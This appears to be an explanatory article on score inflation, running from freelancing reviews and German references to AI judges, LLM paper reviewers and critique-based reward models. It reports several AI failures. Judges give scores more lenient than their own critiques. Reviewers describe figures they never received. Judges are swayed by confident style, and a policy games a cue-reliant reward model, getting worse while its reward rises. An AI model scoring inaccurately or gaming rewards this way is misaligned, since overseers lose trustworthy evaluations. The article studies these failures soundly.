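To separate the two explanations, Filippas and colleagues used the comments. They trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict a client's score from the words and short phrases in the comments, then applied it to all the later reviews. The result is a text-implied score by the standards of the early years. If clients' comments become more positive, this score rises too. If clients give more stars for the same comments, only the given score rises. The share of the rise due to inflation is then

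$$\frac{\text{rise in given score}-\text{rise in text-implied score}}{\text{rise in given score}}.$$

In the quarterly averages the team used for this comparison, the given score rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the text-implied score reached only 4.25. Inflation therefore accounts for (0.90 − 0.29)/0.90, or about 68%, of the rise, and greater satisfaction for about 32%. When the team trained the program on 10,555 reviews from a later period, inflation's share was 57%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the study, put it at 35–45% or more. In the abstract of the version they published in 2022, Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute "much of" the rise to inflation.

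Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates of inflation as lower bounds, because comments can inflate too. One client described a freelancer's work as the "most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If clients now write "great" where they used to write "good", the score implied by the text rises even if they are no more satisfied, and the method counts some inflation as better work.

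But the method can also err in the other direction. A program that can't predict scores perfectly will tend to predict scores close to the average of its training data. If clients do become more satisfied, the text-implied score will rise by less than it should, and the shortfall will look like inflation. Suppose the program detects only 60% of a real improvement. The rise of 0.29 would then reflect a true rise of 0.48, and the share due to inflation would fall from 68% to 46%. The 60% is invented, but it illustrates why the published estimates may not be lower bounds.

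The team also made a simpler comparison, without a program, of the scores given with identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores also rose for stock praise such as "good job". Inflation therefore seems real, even if its exact share of the rise is uncertain.

Scores can also change abruptly when a site changes how it collects them. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines BlaBlaCar, a service that matches drivers with passengers. The average rating shifted sharply each time BlaBlaCar made seemingly minor changes to its rating system. The sentiment of the comments, measured with a French language model, rose only slightly and smoothly over the whole period.

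### A private score becomes public

Alongside the usual public feedback, the freelancing site also asked clients privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. About 15% of clients answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public score of three stars or less in the same period. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave about four stars or more. Clients who were happy in private almost never gave a bad public score.

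In June 2014 the site changed the private question to a 0-to-10 rating of how likely the client was to recommend the freelancer. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly and the public comments became more positive. If clients were honest in their private scores, the public scores and comments were both becoming inflated.

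There is some evidence that the private answers were also more valid. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites a test by oDesk, a freelancing site, in which private feedback predicted later feedback better than public feedback did. This was true even when the later feedback was public, though we might expect earlier public scores to predict that better. Later feedback is only other clients' opinion, but it does come from separate contracts.

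In March 2015 the site began showing each freelancer's average private score to prospective clients. It updated the average only after five new scores, so freelancers couldn't tell which client had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately.

That alone doesn't prove inflation, because the newly visible scores might have helped clients hire better freelancers. Filippas and colleagues therefore trained another program on reviews from before the change to predict the private score from the comments. The predicted score barely moved after the change. The gap between the given and predicted scores widened by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.14 when they compared each client with that client's own earlier behaviour. In their preferred estimate, the gap widened by 0.07 points immediately and then by about 0.01 a month, for a total of roughly 0.2 points after a year.

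The private score inflated by only two-tenths of a point on a scale of 0 to 10 once later clients could see it. The site changed the rules for everyone at once, so the researchers had no comparison group of clients whose answers stayed private. Something else that happened around March 2015 could have contributed to the increase.

### Why clients inflate their scores

Filippas and colleagues explain inflation by the cost of giving a bad score. In their model, a client who received bad work gains a benefit $b$ from telling the truth. A bad score lowers the freelancer's future pay by $\Delta w$, and the client feels some fraction $c$ of that loss, through guilt or because the freelancer complains. The client gives an honest bad score only if

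$$b > c\,\Delta w.$$

While the private score stayed hidden, $\Delta w$ was close to zero, so clients had nothing to lose by being honest. Publishing the score raised $\Delta w$, and some clients rated more kindly.

The researchers also suggest why scores kept rising for years. A 4 is a compliment when the average is 3.7, but when the average is 4.85, other clients read it as a warning. A mildly disappointed client who doesn't want to harm the freelancer therefore has to give more than a 4. This raises the average further, which makes a 4 even more harmful.

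This account is plausible, but the basic version of the model doesn't produce it. With only a good and a bad score available, lying makes a good score less informative, so freelancers lose less by not having one. With the paper's illustrative values, where a successful job is worth 1, a bad score lowers pay by 0.36 if every client is honest and by 0.18 if none is. Inflation therefore slows and stops. The loss could grow if clients always told the truth about terrible work and lied only about mediocre work, because a bad score would then be a surer sign of a terrible freelancer. An appendix to the paper explores such a version.

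The team thinks that guilt matters more than fear of retaliation, since clients became more generous even though freelancers couldn't identify them. They also cite a study of Airbnb, which found that hiding reviews until both sides had submitted theirs cut the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. But they acknowledge that clients may instead have felt pressured because freelancers began telling them how much the private score mattered.

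If raters inflate scores out of concern for the person being rated, they should inflate product reviews less. Filippas and colleagues cite lower and more varied scores on product-review sites, and a study of Amazon in which the average review became more negative over time.

### The grades hidden in German references

An employee who leaves a German company can demand a reference that covers performance and conduct. The reference has to be true, because the next employer will rely on it, and benevolent, meaning it must not make the employee's career needlessly harder. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *9 AZR 584/13* (2014) that a reference has to be benevolent only as far as the truth allows.

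German employers write references in stock phrases that sound kind and each stand for a grade. IHK Nürnberg, a chamber of commerce, lists the phrases for the top two grades in a leaflet, and the 2014 judgment explains the phrase for the third.

| Phrase | Literal meaning | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit" | always to our fullest satisfaction | Very good |
| "stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit" | always to our full satisfaction | Good |
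| "zur vollen Zufriedenheit" | to our full satisfaction | Satisfactory |

Someone who didn't know the code would take "to our full satisfaction" as high praise, much as an outsider might misread a supervisor who calls a trainee doctor "good". The Federal Labour Court explains that "satisfaction" here refers to how the work compares with what employers usually expect in a similar job, not to the employer's feelings. "Always" means the work was better than expected, not that the employee never made a mistake. The superlative "vollste" (fullest) is odd even in German, since nothing is fuller than full, and the court saw no need for employers to add "allervollste" (fullest of all) as a higher grade.

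An employer can't avoid the code by handing over a list of grades. In *9 AZR 262/20* (2021), the court held that a table resembling a school report doesn't normally satisfy the employee's right to a reference, because it leaves no room for individual distinctions. Employers therefore have to write prose, but one coded sentence, the overall verdict, gets much of the attention. The law firm Heuking, in *Appraisal of performance in references* (2015), calls it "frequently the all-important sentence for personnel managers".

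People who know about the code may also find hidden meanings that aren't there. In a case the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided in 2011, an employee objected to a reference saying that his employer had "got to know" him as interested and motivated, because he thought the phrase secretly implied the opposite. The court disagreed, because an unbiased reader would see a good evaluation that matched the good overall grade. Omissions can invite the same suspicion. Employers often end a favourable reference by thanking the employee, but IHK München's *Bundesarbeitsgericht zur Schlussformel in Arbeitszeugnissen* reports a 2012 ruling that employees have no right to such thanks.

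### Which grade is average?

In the 2014 case, a receptionist and office worker had left a dental practice after a year. The practice was willing to certify that she had worked "to our full satisfaction". She wanted "always to our full satisfaction", which would have raised her grade from satisfactory to good.

Two lower courts sided with her, partly because of data on how common good grades had become. A University of Erlangen-Nuremberg study of 802 references had found that 86.6% graded the employee's performance as good or very good. According to the legal periodical Arbeitsrecht aktiv (2014), the appeal court asked why an employee should have to prove she wasn't in the weakest 13.4%.

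The Federal Labour Court overturned the decision. It held that "satisfactory" is the average grade because it lies in the middle of the scale, no matter how often employers give better ones. An employee who wants a higher grade has to present facts that justify it and, if the employer disputes them, prove them. In *10 AZR 699/13* (2014), a dispute about performance pay, the court had put the burden of proof on whoever claims that performance was above or below normal. By the same logic, an employer who grades someone below satisfactory has to prove that the work was worse than average.

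Employees can face a heavy burden in proving that they deserve an above-average reference. In *1 Sa 55/15* (2015), the Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg, a regional labor court, held that one year of work officially rated "very good" and rewarded with a bonus didn't justify such a reference for a job that had lasted more than three years. The employee also had to say what he had done well, not just name witnesses.

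The 86.6% figure has its own weaknesses. All the references belonged to employees of one staffing company, Manpower, and only about 13 of the 802 came from health care, the receptionist's field. Some of the employees must also have deserved their grades. But legal commentators cited by the court say that human resources staff themselves blame a tendency to write "courtesy references" to avoid the cost and trouble of a lawsuit. They conclude that a reference no longer reveals anything about how well someone worked.

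The court didn't dispute that employers might be doing this, but called references with undeserved grades untrue, unlawful and unfair to employees who have earned a "good". Employers can also face claims from the next employer, a risk covered in *Arbeitszeugnisse ausstellen und beurteilen* (2025), a guide from the business association vbw. That gives them some reason to be truthful, but the risk that the employee objects probably matters more, because the employee sees the reference at once, while the next employer may never learn that it was false.

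The Federal Labour Court sent the receptionist's case back to the appeal court to examine the facts. It pointed to a bonus the practice had paid her, which suggested that the practice thought better of her work than the reference implied. It also asked whether the practice had graded her down because it was disappointed that she had resigned. Written evaluations can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient.

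### Candour and consequences

The freelancing site shows that people can be candid in a score if it has little effect on the person they are rating. The German references suggest that employers don't stay candid in writing when someone's next job depends on what they write, although nobody measured what the employers privately thought.

Written comments may still be less prone to leniency than numeric scores. Comments on the freelancing site were public all along, yet they inflated less than the stars. Filippas and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower stakes, because the site doesn't average the comments or show them on the profile page where clients first compare freelancers. But they also note that a freelancer finds it harder to complain about the tone of a comment than about a missing star, an advantage that comes from the vagueness of words.

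The German case can't show whether training should trust comments or scores, because the stock phrases work much like a score. An employer who writes "always to our full satisfaction" is choosing a point on a five-point scale. Free descriptions of an employee's work might be more candid than the stock phrases, but we can't tell from the 86.6% figure.

Raters on the freelancing site were lenient even when they were anonymous. German employees know who wrote their references and can go to court over them, so the high grades could come from kindness, fear of a dispute or both.

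## AI judges whose critique and score conflict

An AI judge can give a score that is more lenient than its own critique, even though it doesn't work alongside the people it evaluates and no employee can sue it over a bad reference. School exams are a good place to look for this because examiners mark them against a fixed scheme, so it is fairly clear how many marks each mistake should lose.

### Marking students' maths

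*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real maths exams. Four AI judges scored each answer, using the problem and a model answer with a step-by-step marking scheme. They had to go through the student's steps and say which were right and wrong before giving a score. The table compares their scores with an expert's. The last column averages the squared differences, so it counts large errors more heavily.

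| Judge | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 7.57 |

When a second expert marked 50 of the answers, the two experts agreed exactly on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more, so the scheme was clear enough for people to apply. All four judges did better on solutions that other language models had written, and Gemini's squared error fell from 2.96 to 1.24. That is somewhat reassuring for AI training, where models usually produce the work being judged, though DeepSeek hardly improved.

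An appendix describes four answers that Gemini scored much too high. In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function $f(x)$, find $f(0)$, the function's period and the intervals where it increases, and then prove an inequality. While simplifying, one student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14, and Gemini gave it 11.

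Gemini's critique identifies the line with the mistake and calls it a "Major Error". It then gives full credit for $f(0)$ and the period, and partial credit for the later steps because the student's logic still held for the wrong function. It also notes that the wrong function happens to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval.

There is some reason to mark this way. At $x=0$ both $\sin 2x$ and $2\sin 2x$ are zero, so the mistake doesn't affect $f(0)$, and doubling a sine wave doesn't change its period. Many teachers give credit for sound work that follows an early slip. But the student's proof was about the wrong function, and the expert's scheme treated the mistake as invalidating the later steps.

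Whether Gemini's score and critique conflict therefore depends on the reader. Someone who knows the marking scheme would infer a low score from the critique, while someone who accepts Gemini's lenient policy would infer a score close to 11. The critique contains the fact needed to correct the score, so a pipeline that checked it against the scheme could have got close to 2. The pipeline could not have detected the error from the score of 11 alone.

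Gemini's critique was similarly useful in another of the four cases. A student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and left a term out of a sum. Gemini mentioned both faults but gave 10 points, twice the expert's 5. In the other two cases the critique was as lenient as the score, so trusting the comments over the score would still have given the wrong result. Gemini praised an incomplete derivation as an efficient alternative method and treated missing algebra as implied.

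Mao and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate large over-scores, so the cases don't show how often a judge names an error and then deducts too little for it. The team sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least two points. The main disagreement was about how severely to penalise a mistake in 26 of them, gaps in the logic in 20, and missing or unusual working in 18. We would expect the critique to mention the error when the dispute is about severity, but the team didn't count how often it did. When the team told Gemini to verify the solution before scoring, the share of answers it got wrong by two points or more rose from 29% to 35%, which makes sense if the problem was often the size of the penalty rather than spotting the error.

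### AI models as paper reviewers

A paper reviewer has no marking scheme and must decide how much each weakness matters, which leaves more room for leniency. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for the clear rejects, 5.4 for the borderline papers and 6.8 for the clear accepts. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When they also received the papers' figures, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 8.1.

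The comments were not much better than the scores. In 55 of the papers, Alharbi planted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. With an ordinary prompt, the models' reviews identified 12.1% of the errors. A short instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. Adding the figures made the models give higher scores and catch fewer errors. When the models were not given the figures, half of their reviews still described figures.

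Alharbi then gave one of the models each paper with its AI reviews and asked it to accept or reject the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6. Reading the comments therefore made no measurable improvement, but these comments were weak and had little to contribute.

Both of those models are old, and some newer ones score far less generously. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 ICLR 2026 papers for *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* The median score from both GPT and Claude was 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, the same as the human medians. Gemini's medians were two points higher. None of the three models scored papers chosen for talks clearly higher than those accepted as posters,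 although the human reviewers did.

A paper's score can depend more on which model judges it than on the paper's quality. In *Style Over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had six models score the same 504 papers, and the models' average scores ranged from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL. A 6 is well above average for GPT-5.5 but well below average for Qwen3 VL, so engineers can't simply pool raw scores from several judges.

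Scores can also be useless because they barely vary, even when they aren't especially high. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored nearly every paper between 6 and 7 regardless of quality. People who used AI to help write their reviews did distinguish good papers from bad ones, but they were kinder to weak papers than unaided reviewers were.

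In the same study, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews that 230 papers had received and asked it to decide on acceptance, as an area chair would. It accepted 44 of the papers, while the conference had accepted 107. GPT-4o was thus strict when it worked from other reviewers' evaluations, although it had been lenient when it scored papers itself. GPT models also inferred scores that were too low from the baseball fans' explanations. GPT-4o may have misunderstood the conference's scale, on which an 8 is a very good score. But the result is still a reason for caution about using a model's reading of comments to check its own scores, because the two tasks may have opposite biases.

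### Counting the complaints

A simpler way to get a signal from comments is to count them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads a paper and returns a list of problems, each attached to a passage. They ran it on well-regarded and poorly regarded papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, grouped by citations, awards and review scores. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, averaged 22.15 comments on the poorly regarded papers and 15.78 on the well-regarded ones. Given one paper from each group, it made more comments on the poorly regarded one 83% of the time, with ties counted as half.

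Counting only the moderately serious comments raised the figure to 91%, while the number of minor complaints was weakly related to quality.

This doesn't show that comments work better than scores. Nguyen and colleagues chose papers from the extremes, which are easier to tell apart, and didn't ask the same models for scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead sampled accepted and rejected ICLR submissions at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time. Nobody has yet compared comments and scores on the same papers with the same judge.

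OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 also found 71.6% of the errors that the team had planted in otherwise sound papers, while GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%. Both figures are far above the 12% and 22% in Alharbi's audit, but the planted errors were different, so better models and software may not explain the whole gap. Combined comments from six models covered 83.3% of the errors.

Finding more errors also brings false alarms. People who tried the public version of OpenAIReview liked 1.44 of its comments for every one they disliked, and most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicking. A pipeline that deducted a point for every comment would mark down good work for problems that don't exist.

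### Confident writing moves both signals

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that writing a paper in a confident style can change both an AI judge's score and its critique, which makes a mismatch between the two less likely to expose the trick. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 papers in a confident style and in a hedged style while keeping the content the same. All six reviewing models tended to score the confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version for 40% of papers and the hedged version for 6%. With a cut-off of 4.5, 21.0% of papers would have passed only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

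The critiques shifted in the same direction. Reviews of the confident versions were more positive about presentation, but also about methods, theory and the paper's contribution, none of which had changed. Across all reviews, the share of positive remarks correlated with the score at 0.81. A system that looked for gaps between critique and score would probably have missed this kind of gaming.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that hedging lowers scores than that confidence raises them. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, a rate few researchers reach. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six models, while the hedged versions scored lower with all six. Some of the penalty may be fair, since a reader could reasonably take a heavily hedged claim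 to be a weaker one, although automated checks suggested that the rewriting had preserved the content.

### Similar scores for different reasons

Some of the human reviewers at ICLR 2026 had an AI model write their reviews, against the conference's rules. A detection tool classified about 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human reviews on about 9,000 papers that had at least one of each. The AI-written reviews scored papers 4.43 on average, and the human reviews 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.

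The reviews differed more in their arguments than in their scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviewers were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would scale. A language model sorted the reviews into these categories, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found slightly different contrasts in emphasis. In their sample, AI reviewers complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and human reviewers about computing costs.

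These differences could matter in training even if the average scores were identical. Training on the AI reviewers' scores would reward a policy more for adding details about reproducibility and less for writing clearly. Engineers could predict this by reading the critiques, but not by looking at an average score.

### Critique first or verdict first?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A judge's critique can therefore influence its verdict only if the critique comes first. A critique written afterward can only explain a decision already made. Many developers ask for the critique first, on the theory that a judge should think before it decides.

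Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested that theory by training models on the results. They used medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria for a good answer. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and a formula turned the verdicts into a reward:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the reward. The critique can affect the reward only by changing the verdict.

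The team trained two small policies with GRPO, using eight answers to each question. One judge was weak (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) and the other stronger (GPT-OSS-20B). A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four tests. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons for each change in the judge's format.

Policies trained with the verdict first did best in 12 of the 16 comparisons, counting two ties. They did best in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge, but in only four of the eight with the stronger one. The published results, averaged over the two policies and four tests on a scale of 0 to 100, show how large the differences were.

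| What the judge wrote | Policies trained with the weaker judge | Policies trained with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True or false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

Moving the verdict to the front added 1.8 points with the weaker judge and almost nothing with the stronger one. Several of the individual gains are also smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

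Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. This would explain why the weaker judge also did better with no critique. The explanation doesn't cover the further point gained by writing a critique after the verdict instead of writing none, because the judge has already decided by then. That difference must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance.

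The order may not have mattered for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, because it is a reasoning model and normally works through a problem before it starts its answer. If it did so here, it had finished reasoning before it wrote either the critique or the verdict. A repeat with a larger policy and a different judge also gave less support to putting the verdict first. Verdict-first beat critique-first on three of the four tests but lost by 3.5 points on the fourth, so critique-first averaged half a point higher.

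### How consistent were the critiques?

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether each critique supported its verdict, given the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. For a "true" verdict, the critique had to support every part of the criterion. For a "false" verdict, it had to identify at least one part as missing, contradicted or insufficient. The model counted a critique as inconsistent if it was too vague to support either verdict.

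This audit covered eight settings, combining two policies, two judges and two subjects. Critiques that came after the verdict were more consistent with it in seven of them. We would expect this if the judge wrote the critiques to fit the verdict, much as a supervisor may tone down written comments to match a rating. The consistency isn't evidence that the verdicts were right, and a judge can also reach a correct verdict with a faulty critique. The study doesn't report whether a verdict is more likely to be wrong when the critique doesn't support it, which would be more useful to know for an oversight pipeline.

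Accuracy improved less than consistency. The team treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, and verdict-first was the most accurate of the three formats in five of the eight settings. Verdict-first judges were more lenient than critique-first judges, correctly passing more of the criteria that an answer had met but also wrongly passing more that it hadn't. This leniency does little harm under GRPO if it applies equally to every answer.

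GPT-OSS-120B audited the judges, was one of the three models that set the correct verdicts, and graded the final policies, so any bias it has could affect all three results. Its close relation to GPT-OSS-20B is another reason for caution about comparisons between the two judges.

### True or false, or a score from 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues also compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. The scores produced better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. Yet with that judge, the scores were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings. The team concludes that better judgments don't always produce better policies.

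Their explanation is that a finer scale separates answers that would otherwise tie, which gives GRPO more to learn from. In all eight settings, the 0-to-10 scale left fewer pairs of answers with the same reward. But ties may matter less than this suggests. In one setting, when the stronger judge gave only true-or-false verdicts, all eight answers received the same reward in 38.8% of groups, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. When the judge wrote a critique first, the figure was 6.2%. The two resulting policies still did about equally well on the medical tests.

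The accuracy comparison is also less direct than it appears. A true-or-false verdict counted as right only if it matched the majority vote. A score was compared with the average of the three models' scores, and a judge that missed by one point still earned 90% credit.

The published prompt for the 0-to-10 format lists the score before the explanation, whereas the true-or-false format it was compared with put the critique first. If the judges followed that order, the experiment changed both the scale and the order, and it is fairer to compare the 0-to-10 scores with true-or-false verdicts that also came before the critique. In that comparison, the weaker judge trained better policies with true or false on all eight tests, while the stronger judge trained better policies with 0 to 10 on seven of the eight. A finer scale seems to help only if the judge is good enough to use it.

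Having the judge assess all of a question's criteria at once also reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the weaker judge more lenient, especially towards criteria near the start and middle of the list.

The critique can be useful even when it adds nothing to the reward. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a judge write advice on an answer, then had the policy revise the answer once without further training. The policy received the advice but no score. Its answers improved in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

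### Thinking before judging

Reasoning may still be useful despite the results for verdict-first judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges held stable preferences. They had 13 language models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They also checked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

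Reasoning for longer made a model slightly more consistent. Having it write its own criteria for the question before comparing the answers helped more, cutting the reversals by 16.1% and the more general contradictions by 11.0%.

A judge with stable preferences can still write critiques that contradict its verdicts, so these findings don't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. The two studies may even fit together, since criteria describe what a good answer needs, and a judge that writes them first applies the same standard to every answer. A critique is an opinion of one answer, and a wrong critique can lead the judge to a wrong verdict. No experiment has directly compared writing criteria first with writing a critique first, though one would be easy to run.

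### What a written score leaves out

Before an AI judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A pipeline that uses only the written score discards those probabilities.

Suppose a judge reads the trial analysis that counts forty patients twice, and isn't sure whether the double-counting is real. It assigns a probability of 55% to an 8 and 45% to a 2. For a sound analysis, it assigns 90% to an 8 and 10% to a 7. If the judge always writes the most probable score, both analyses get an 8. A pipeline with access to the probabilities can calculate the expected score instead:

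$$\bar s=\sum_s s\,p(s)$$

That gives $0.55\times 8+0.45\times 2=5.3$ for the flawed analysis and $0.9\times 8+0.1\times 7=7.9$ for the sound one. The 0.45 probability of a score of 2 now lowers the flawed analysis's reward. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but an engineer can get a similar result by asking for the score many times and averaging the results, which costs more.

The expected score also has weaknesses. A 5.3 makes the analysis look mediocre when the judge's probabilities were split between good and worthless. Those probabilities may also be badly calibrated, so that scores given a 45% probability are right much more or less often than that.

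The order of critique and score matters here too. If the judge writes a critique $c$ first, the probability of each score depends on what the critique says. The overall probability is an average over all the critiques that the judge might have written:

$$p(s)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(s\mid c)$$

A critique that mentions the double-counting will shift nearly all the probability towards a score of 2, while one that misses it will shift nearly all of it towards 8. The probabilities after a single critique therefore show little of the judge's initial uncertainty. To measure that uncertainty, the pipeline would have to average the scores from several critiques or ask for the score before the critique.

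The choice of scale can also change the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini evaluate the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Switching from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of the others moved the converted score by more than 10 points in 14.2% of cases and by more than 20 points in 5.7%. The scale mattered more for tasks that called for judgment, such as evaluating writing, than for maths problems with a definite answer.

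Unusual scales moved scores the most. A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 24% of scores by more than 10 points, and one from 6.2 to 7.2 moved about 82%, probably because the model tends to write round numbers. If it writes 7 for a perfect answer on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the score converts to only 80 out of 100. Few engineers would choose such a scale, but even the ordinary scale of 0 to 100 moved 24% of scores on an instruction-following test.

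Part of the 14.2% is probably random and unrelated to the scale. The same scale, from 0.74 to 1.48, moved about 16% of scores in a separate test on the same six sets of tasks, and random variation between runs could explain much of that difference.

### What a critique leaves out

Critiques can omit flaws too. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained language models to critique summaries and compared how well the models wrote critiques with how well they could tell whether a summary was flawed. The results suggested that even large models could detect some flaws that they did not mention in their critiques.

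Those models were far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap may have changed a lot. But the finding is the opposite of what happened in Gemini's exam marking, where the critique named an error that the score barely reflected. If a judge gives an answer a low score but mentions no flaws in its critique, the score may still reflect a real flaw, and a pipeline that always followed the critique would reward that answer.

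## Reward models that pick the right answer for the wrong reason

A reward model can give the right preference label for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and turns to a chatbot. One answer sympathises and offers advice, while the other lectures about anxiety and the brain. A reward model correctly preferred the sympathetic answer, but its critique praised the bulleted list. An engineer who checked only the label would count this as a success, but a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to write more lists without becoming kinder.

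The reward models in this section write a critique before giving a label. In training, they usually receive a reward of 1 if the label matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, with no separate reward for the critique.

### Guessing between two answers

A reward model that compares two answers can pick the better one half the time by guessing, whereas a model solving a maths problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 would guess correctly only once in a thousand tries. To limit lucky guesses, engineers who train models on maths often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a choice between two answers can't be rewritten in this way.

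They tested how much this matters, first on 500 maths problems, where models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. For preferences, they used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and explained their choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from each model's critique and from the human comments, then checked whether they matched. The third column below shows how often a right label came with a flawed critique, meaning one that differed too much from the human comments.

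| Model | Right labels | Flawed critiques among right labels | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 24% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65% | 44% | 54% |

The last column isn't from the paper. It assumes that a model either knows the real reason or tosses a coin. If it picks the right label a fraction $a$ of the time, the lucky share of its right labels is

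$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If a reward model guesses between the two answers whenever it can't identify the right reason, one that is right 80% of the time would identify the reason for 60% of pairs and guess correctly on another 20%, so a quarter of its right labels would be luck. The measured rates of right labels with wrong reasons are roughly this size, so luck alone could explain much of the problem.

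Reward models that reach the right answer through surface cues are more worrying than those that guess correctly, because a policy can learn to produce the cues. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that were right on about 74% and 75% of HelpSteer3 pairs. If lucky guesses were the only cause, about 35% of each model's correct verdicts would have flawed critiques, but the measured rates were 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. RRM-32B probably relied more on cues such as formatting, and a policy trained on its verdicts got worse while the policy's reward kept rising.

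The contrast with maths is also smaller than it looks. A solution that uses an unusual method can still be valid, whereas this test counts a critique as flawed if it makes a good point that the human annotators didn't mention. The team checked the matching method on only 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 45. Some of the 26% may be errors by the checker.

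### Extra credit for matching reasons

Zongqi Wang and colleagues propose paying the reward model for its reasons as well as its label:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the label is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda m & \text{if the label is right}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the critique matches the human comments closely enough and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight given to the match. A critique with the wrong label gets no reward, however good its reasons. The team found that wrong labels almost always came with flawed critiques, so this rule discards few good ones.

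To decide whether a critique matches, a language model counts the key arguments in it and in the human comments. Precision $P$ is the share of the critique's arguments that also appear in the comments, and recall $Q$ is the share of the comments' arguments that appear in the critique. The two combine into a similarity score called F1, which has to exceed 0.5:

$$F_1=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

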